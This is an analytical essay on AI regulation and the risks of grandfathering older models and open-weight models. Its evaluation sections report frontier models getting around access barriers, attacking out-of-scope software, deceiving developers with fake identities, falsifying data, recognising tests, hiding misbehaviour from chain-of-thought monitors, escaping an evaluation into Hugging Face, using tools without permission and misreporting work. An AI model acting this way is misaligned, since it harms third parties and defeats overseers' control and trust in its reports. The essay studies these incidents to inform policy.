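New York's RAISE Act ended up with almost the same rules as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original required a safety and security protocol, with protections against "critical harm" and details of testing. The amendment replaced the protocol with a framework copied from California's and added the release report.

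The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) ties one duty to continued operation. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years. Because this covers operating a model, it applies to models released long before that date. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

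Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the release reports and the disclosure statement closely follow New York's, and the framework and annual audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company is meeting its duties, including following its own framework, but doesn't have to test any models. Because the audits are annual, they could still reveal that a company hadn't retested older models as it had promised.

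| Law | Duties at release | Duties while a model is in use | Continuing duties on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and a summary of training data | Continuous risk assessment for systemic-risk models, current documentation, incident reports | Copyright policy, internal governance of systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | Transparency report | Incident reports within 15 days | Framework, reviewed yearly |
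| New York, RAISE Act | Transparency report | Incident reports within 72 hours, current disclosure statement | Framework, reviewed yearly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency report | Incident reports within 72 hours, current disclosure statement | Framework, reviewed yearly, and annual audit, both from 2028 |

The incident reports cover old and new models equally, but they are mostly required only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

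Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They have no matching duty for models in public use. A company could therefore report regularly on a model that only its staff can use, while having published no report since release, or none at all, on an older product with millions of users.

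These rules probably won't keep many new models off the market. A company that already publishes a system card, a long document about a model's abilities and risks, can put the required information there. Even if a report cost $1 million, an invented figure that is probably too high, that would be at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The scrubbers that new coal boilers needed cost many times more.

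### How an older model can escape

An older model can fall outside a strict rule in three ways, and each has a counterpart in the earlier cases.

1. **The law exempts it.** Congress did this for older coal boilers. Article 111(2) does it for high-risk systems, and Article 111(3) does it for general-purpose models until August 2027.
2. **Only a release sets off the duty.** The law doesn't mention older models, but they never do the thing that triggers it. California, New York and Illinois wrote their transparency reports this way. Screening of new chemicals worked similarly.
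3. **Nobody updates the test results.** The rule covers every model equally, but an older one passed its tests when the tests were weaker. Many old pesticides survived in much the same way, on missing or inadequate tumour studies.

Each of these needs its own fix. Repealing an exemption doesn't help if the duty applies only when a model is released, and a duty that covers models in use achieves little if the company can rely on a test from three years ago.

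Many older models also fall outside the state laws because of their size. Under those laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Small new models fall outside too, but the threshold still favours older models, which generally used less computing. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to improve it.

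### Whether anyone tests a released model again

Of the ways a released model can escape a rule, outdated test results are the hardest for outsiders to detect. People may get better at using a model after its release, by writing better instructions or connecting it to better software, so its measured abilities rise even though its parameters stay the same.

Suppose a company refuses to release any model that can complete more than 40 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. In 2025 model A scores 30 percent and goes on sale. By 2026 the testers have better methods, and A would score 55 percent if retested, but no one retests it. A new model, B, scores 45 percent with the better methods, and the company holds it back. Customers keep using A, the more dangerous model. The company has applied the same limit to both models, with the same result as exempting A.

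EU law covers systemic-risk models both before and after release. The European Commission's guidelines require developers to assess each model's risks continuously throughout its life, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance, commits its signatories to the same principle. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a signatory runs lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release. It then monitors the model on the market and fully assesses it again before updating its report on the model. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

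How often a signatory retests an old model still depends on how it interprets those duties. The Commission also expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. If an older model scores 30 percent with one evaluator and 55 percent with another a year later, it may be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what users have learned in that time and how much from the change of test.

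The American laws mostly leave retesting to the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published one before any law required it. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework has to cover. They include how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding to release a model or start using it extensively inside the company, but not how often it tests a model that is already on sale.

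The law requires a company to review its framework every year, but not its models. A company could adopt a much better test in its 2027 framework and apply it only to models released from then on. It would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, but it wouldn't have to say how its older models would score on it.

A promise to retest becomes legally binding once a company makes it. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes published promises more reliable, but it may lead companies to promise less, since a company that never mentions retesting can't be fined for failing to do it. A ban on misleading statements also applies to old models. A developer that keeps citing 2025 results it knows are badly out of date takes a legal risk, though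 it can avoid that risk by no longer citing them.

### Arguments about grandfathering AI models

Lawyers already call Article 111(3) "grandfathering", and not always as a criticism. Simmons & Simmons calls the provision sensible because companies need a lot of time and effort to work out what the rules require and comply. The firm also saw it as a partial remedy for developers who would otherwise have had to meet the August 2025 deadline for modified models.

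Giving older models extra time is reasonable because the information needed may no longer exist, whereas a developer can plan a new model's records and tests before training starts. Missing data was also the EPA's usual reason for leaving old pesticides alone, but the EU's provision is better designed because it has a fixed end date. That also answers Nash and Revesz's objection to exemptions without significant limits.

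California's legislature gave a different reason for regulating some models less strictly. In SB 53's findings, it said that the law should follow the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. This reason concerns which companies can afford to comply, and it assumes that the most capable models are the most dangerous. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Frontier models fall behind as newer ones overtake them, so this concern could eventually apply to models that were at the frontier when SB 53 passed.

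## Older models that developers still control

If a rule kept a new hosted model off the market, people would keep using an older one that the developer still runs. The rule would raise total risk only if the new model was less risky, people would have switched to it, and the developer wasn't about to retire the older one. The best-documented comparison is between two models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The newer one behaved better in most everyday tests but was far better at hacking, so whether it was less risky overall depends largely on how likely that ability was to cause a disaster.

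### Everyday failures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the tests concern harms that grow with use, as the harm from pesticide residues does:

- Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.
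- OpenAI placed the models in work tasks just after they had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often they tried to get around it.
- OpenAI gave the models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and counted unauthorised payments, data leaks and similar outcomes. The models had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, as they do by default for customers.
- OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had each model redo the last step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

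| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Break-even displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt injection works in 15 attempts | 27.0 percent | 8.5 percent | 0.31 |
| Tries to get around a barrier | 64 percent | 19 percent | 0.30 |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work | 8.0 percent | 3.0 percent | 0.38 |
| Receives a serious flag on a coding task | 0.135 percent | 0.063 percent | 0.47 |

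The last column divides the newer model's failure rate by the older one's. On these figures, releasing GPT-6 Astra lowered total risk if at least half the uses of it replaced uses of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made most of the tests deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The ratios are more useful, but there are several reasons to think they overstate the newer model's advantage.

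OpenAI built some of its tests from cases its existing models handled badly. Its jailbreak tests check whether a user can trick a model into giving harmful help, and they used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. A newer model can look safer on such a test partly because nobody has yet searched as hard for its weaknesses.

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks against 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so visible awareness doesn't explain the gap. But a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated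 research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had only a few days for testing and the model often recognised the tests.

The newer model's failures may also be harder to catch. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and found that GPT-6 Astra's was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. A newer model could therefore fail less often but leave more failures undetected. In an invented example, monitors catch 90 of the older model's 100 failures and miss 10, but catch only 35 of the newer model's 50 and miss 15. It is unclear whether the real figures follow this pattern, because the finding came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI has added monitoring to all customer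 use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

Finally, some of the improvement doesn't require a new model. Instructions about asking for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in the office tasks from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. A developer can add instructions, filters or monitoring to an older hosted model for all its customers at once. A regulator comparing an older model with a newer one should use the older model's risk after such fixes, which may be much lower than its risk today.

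### Attacks on targets outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a large difference in the opposite direction. It put GPT-6 Astra into simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI was testing whether the model would go beyond the exercise and attack other people's software.

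Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5, which is older still, completed none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on it. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Based on the completion rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the break-even displacement rate is 4.6, so blocking the newer model would have reduced risk unless each use of it replaced at least that many uses of the older one.

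AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, and everything the models attacked was simulated. The wording of the task also mattered. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The first rate, about 12 percent, is well below 29.2 percent, so the two figures must cover different runs or outcomes. Neither is a dependable estimate of how often the model would do this in practice.

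The newer model did better in OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour. The company gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that was outside the assignment but also contained an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Both results can be right, because a model may learn to leave one kind of target alone but not others. OpenAI wrote its test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents escaped a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company says it didn't train GPT-6 Astra on similar traps, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. AISI's test used a different target, open-source software on what looked like the live internet.

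AISI's main figure reflects skill as well as willingness, because it counts completed attacks. As a hypothetical example, if both models attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in nearly all of them, the results would be close to AISI's even though the models were equally willing. A difference in skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since AISI also found more attack activity of other kinds. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

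The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, isn't safe in this respect either. In an incident that AISI investigated, agents in a hacking exercise took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Blocking GPT-6 Astra would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already attacked outsiders at least twice, though with its hacking filters off.

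Other successors show no clear pattern. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" and that of its successor, Opus 5.5, "low". These verbal ratings can't go into the inequality, but they are a reason not to assume that each new model is safer than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the system card for the next Astra model, which OpenAI released in November. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI also found that it was less resistant to jailbreaks, and made it more cautious about high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI's safety work, argued that equal scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

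### Risks that begin with a new ability

Cancer risk from pesticide residues rises in proportion to exposure. The risk of many AI failures rises with use in much the same way. For example, each coding task carries a small chance that the model will delete something important.

Some catastrophes depend instead on whether a model can do a particular thing at all. A model that can't break into a well-defended network adds no risk of such a break-in even if people use it a billion times, but once a model can, a single malicious user might be enough to cause one.

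AISI's hacking tests show how abruptly this can change. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers didn't plant any route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

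The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, and no security staff were there to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular found smaller gains on many individual hacking tasks. The success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent for simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent for finding and exploiting software flaws, while the model's ability to avoid detection hardly changed. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but hadn't successfully attacked fully hardened ones.

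The original inequality, which compares the old risk a new product removes with the new risk it adds, has no place for a danger of this kind. It needs another term:

displacement rate × old risk per use > new risk per use + (capability risk ÷ number of uses)

A ban on the new model raises total risk when this condition holds. Capability risk is the increase in the chance of a catastrophe from making the new model available, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. Pesticide risks could all be counted in cancers, but deleted files and attacks on power grids need a common unit, so the example below measures harm in dollars.

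The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people would use the new model a billion times while it is on sale, and every ten uses of it would replace nine uses of the old one. The old model does 10 cents of harm per use on average, and the new one does 4 cents. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The two cases differ only in how much the new model adds to the chance of that catastrophe.

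| | Small increase in ability | Large increase in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Old model's everyday harm removed by release | $90 million | $90 million |
| New model's everyday harm | $40 million | $40 million |
| Capability risk | $1 million | $100 million |
| Effect of blocking the new model | Raises total harm by $49 million | Lowers total harm by $50 million |

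In both cases, the successor does less than half as much harm in everyday use, but blocking it is still the safer choice in the second. The reduction in everyday harm and the added risk of catastrophe balance when the extra chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000.

Unlike in the pesticide inequality, the number of uses matters here. If people used the new model ten billion times, the everyday saving would be $500 million, and blocking the model would raise total harm by $400 million even in the second case. This assumes that the chance of catastrophe doesn't rise with use. If it rose in proportion, the extra term would be another risk per use and the original inequality would be enough. The chance probably rises with use, but less than proportionally. A popular model is likely to have more malicious users, though a single one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

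With hops, the old fungicides' estimated risk was at least 1,000 times that of the new one, so even large errors wouldn't have changed the answer. Here the answer reverses if the true chance of a catastrophe is more than 50 times the figure in the first case, or less than half the figure in the second. Estimates of that chance could easily be wrong by that much. The calculation also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Anyone who thinks an irreversible disaster is worse than its average cost suggests should block the new model at a lower probability of catastrophe.

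The capability term can shrink when an earlier model already has the same dangerous ability, because the first model with that ability adds most of the risk. If a regulator had allowed GPT-6 Astra and then blocked GPT-6.2 Astra for solving the Zero Energy test, it would have kept little new danger off the market, since GPT-6 Astra had solved the test too. The block would have kept the median cost of a successful attack at $429 instead of $168, which could still matter to attackers who run thousands of attempts. OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released to customers with a "High" ability to advance AI development, and a separate capability term would apply to that ability.

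Defenders can use the same ability. In pre-release testing, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had discovered two previously unknown software flaws, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. If defenders get access first and fix many flaws, the capability becomes less risky and might even become a benefit. A short delay can therefore have a lasting effect, whereas delaying a safer pesticide only prolonged exposure to the older one.

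### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. The model had become less likely to give up on tasks too early, and Jain described a trade-off between that and staying within bounds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when that could be unsafe.

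On the evidence available, OpenAI reduced total risk by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so this case differs from the Delaney paradox even though older models stayed on sale. Those included GPT-6 Astra and two others that OpenAI had launched the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI described the new model as a regression, so it appears to have been riskier than the older ones. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been safer in ways that didn't feature in the decision.

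The delay was also short. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned. If, contrary to the evidence, GPT-6.1 Astra would have been half as risky as GPT-6 Astra and would have replaced it completely, seven weeks without it would have added the equivalent of three and a half weeks of GPT-6 Astra's everyday risk.

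The wait may have produced a better model, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra still did worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning known obstacles. OpenAI presumably judged the problem smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, since it released that model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back for more time.

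OpenAI judged how much misbehaviour was acceptable, and released GPT-6 Astra even though it received 34 serious flags in the simulated coding tasks. A regulator with a zero-tolerance rule against any model that attacked an out-of-scope target in testing would have refused GPT-6 Astra in September. If the rule applied only to new releases, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed on the market, although it had the same kind of failure and about twice the rate of serious flags. If the rule applied to every model on sale, OpenAI would also have had to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers might have gone back to GPT-5.5.

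A regulator could instead ban every model with a dangerous ability, old or new. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own risk framework, which roughly means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. A ban on models at that level would leave GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less capable at hacking, on sale. The older model would escape the ban much as the committee's hypothetical pesticide X did, but hacking ability, unlike concentration in processed food, is a large part of what makes a product dangerous. The ban could still raise everyday risk, but it would keep out a danger the older model doesn't have.

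### Whether customers would switch

A successor can lower total risk only to the extent that people use it instead of the older model. New hosted models probably displace older ones at higher rates than new fungicides do. A chat service can move its users to a new model by default, while farmers may have to learn a new product or buy new equipment to switch fungicides. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, the units of text that customers pay for, which gives businesses a reason to switch too.

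New abilities also attract new uses, which don't replace any use of the old model. Suppose that of every 100 tasks people give a new model, 60 would have gone to the old one and 40 are long projects the old one couldn't do. The displacement rate is then 0.6. That is still above every break-even rate in the table of everyday failures, but not by much for the coding flags. The 40 new tasks may also be the riskier ones, because a model working alone for hours has more chances to overstep, and tests on old tasks would miss that added risk.

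Customers can also refuse to switch. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. A developer can set the default, but people who have grown attached to a model, or built products around it, will press to keep it.

### How long the older model would stay

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its release, but initially kept it available to software developers. In June 2025, about five weeks after launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 3 the following January, giving that model a planned life of 22 months. Exempt coal boilers, by contrast, stayed in use for decades. A hosted model uses its developer's computing power every day, which is a reason to shut it down once most customers have left.

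In both cases the company moved to withdraw an older model soon after releasing a new one, so blocking the new one would probably have kept the older one in use longer. Two cases are too few to estimate how much longer. If companies retire a model at a fixed interval after the next release, delaying the new model by seven weeks keeps the old one in use about seven weeks longer. A rule that blocked every successor would remove the usual trigger for retirement, and the older model could stay in use for as long as it made money.

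A developer can still withdraw the older model without a replacement, as the EPA could have revoked old pesticide tolerances. But as with pesticides, refusing the successor would make the older model harder to withdraw, because it would look more valuable to the developer and any regulator who reviews it. A regulator could avoid this by setting a retirement date for the older model before deciding on the new one.

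There is therefore most reason to worry about entrenchment when a ban on successors lasts for years, the blocked models have no dangerous new abilities, and the developer does little to make the old model safer. Customers who have no successor to move to may also leave for a competitor, so what matters is the risk of the model they would use instead. Some may choose an open-weight model, which its developer cannot retire.

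## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, the order would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

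Open-weight models escape new rules more completely than old pesticides did. The EPA could have revoked old tolerances, and farmers would then have run out of the products, whereas a downloaded model can be used indefinitely.

The fact that open-weight models cannot be recalled doesn't by itself make it harmful to block a new hosted model, because the downloaded copies stay in circulation either way. Blocking the hosted model adds harm only if that model would have drawn people away from open ones, and if those people's use of open models causes some of the harm.

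### What anyone can do after release

The developer of an open-weight model can stop running it on its own servers, stop publishing updates and keep the next version private. Many businesses use open models through hosting companies, and a government can order the hosting companies in its territory to drop a model. The government can also bar public agencies and regulated firms from using the model, and prosecute people for the harm they do with it.

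None of this affects private copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that after an open release, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards, block users or withdraw the model. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. It also counts permanence as a benefit, because a business can build on an open model knowing that no provider will change or retire it.

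Measures taken after an open-weight model's release work best on people who obey the law, so they mostly remove the least dangerous uses. A government that wants to stop misuse has to act before the release, which may be difficult in the United States because it is unclear whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case the weights are protected.

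### How the laws treat open releases

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers have the same duties whether the model is open or hosted. Those duties are harder to carry out for an open model, since a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines. The Commission can order a recall, but the developer can take down only its own copy.

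Some of the strongest open models have also been trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability than Grok 4, a hosted model that Epoch estimates took more than 80 times as much computing to train, though it calls that estimate speculative. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and newer open models may have passed the threshold.

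The laws in California, New York and Illinois have no exemption for open models, but their computing threshold is higher than the EU's and their heavier duties apply only to large developers. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the $500 million that would make it a large developer. The incident reports these laws require may also miss incidents with open models, because a developer may never hear about one involving somebody else's copy.

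The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework doesn't cover open models so far. If a freeze on new models copied that coverage, it could stop hosted frontier models but let strong open ones through, even from developers within the law's reach.

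### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether an older open model could replace a blocked hosted one depends partly on how far the open model lags behind. Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. It rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

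The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run its own tests of Chinese open models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers CAISI's April tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released the previous December. The newest figure, for hacking, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reports that GLM-5.3 scored in October where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

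| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
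| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimated that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would bring Epoch's figure close to CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek.

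It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July figures seemed to show the gap narrowing. But it warned that they didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch's October figure may mean that open models hadn't yet caught up with that jump, though AISI and Epoch use different tests.

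A model that trails the leading ones can still do harm. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Even so, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

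### Who would switch to a new hosted model

No one seems to have measured the displacement rate between hosted and open models. Some evidence about who uses open models, and why, suggests that the rate would differ greatly between groups.

Most people who use chat services probably accept the default model, so a new hosted model would replace older hosted ones for them and have little effect on the use of open models.

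Firms make up a larger part of the market for open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60 percent of American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes firms that run open models on their own machines, but also everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to open models' share of all use.

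Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the congressional investigators that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though the difference per task can be smaller or larger. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The industry newsletter *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

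A better hosted model might win some of these firms back, but probably not those that care most about price. Closed models improved a lot between January and August, but most American requests on OpenRouter still went to open models in August. Firms also have reasons to stay with open models that no hosted model can match, such as keeping their data on their own machines and adapting the model to their work. The Business Software Alliance asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open models partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

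People intent on misuse have the least reason to switch from an open model without safeguards to one that refuses requests and whose developer can close their account. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries.

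Safeguards on hosted models can push legitimate users toward open-weight ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument after the attack, citing Kimi K3 fixing 15 security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That claim came from a single developer, but together with Hugging Face's experience it suggests that a new hosted model with stricter filters could increase the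 use of open models for security work.

These differences matter because an open model's average risk can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model does $100 million of harm a year, $20 million through ordinary users' accidents and $80 million through deliberate misuse by a tiny share of users. A new hosted model would do $4 million of harm a year and take away half the open model's use, all of it ordinary. Multiplying the displacement rate by the average risk suggests that the hosted model would prevent $50 million of harm, so blocking it would add a net $46 million of harm. But the hosted model would prevent only half of the $20 million from accidents, so blocking it would add a net $6 million. If the hosted model also had a dangerous new ability with a capability risk above $6 million a year, blocking it would lower total harm.

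### A freeze, month by month

Suppose a rule had stopped the release of every new closed model from 1 January 2026 but left the existing ones on sale. Epoch's scores give a rough idea of what people could have used at the end of each month.

| End of month | Best closed model, no freeze | Best closed model, with freeze | Best open model, if the freeze covers open releases too | Best open model, if open releases continue |
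|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 154.2 | 154.2 | 146.5 | 146.5 |
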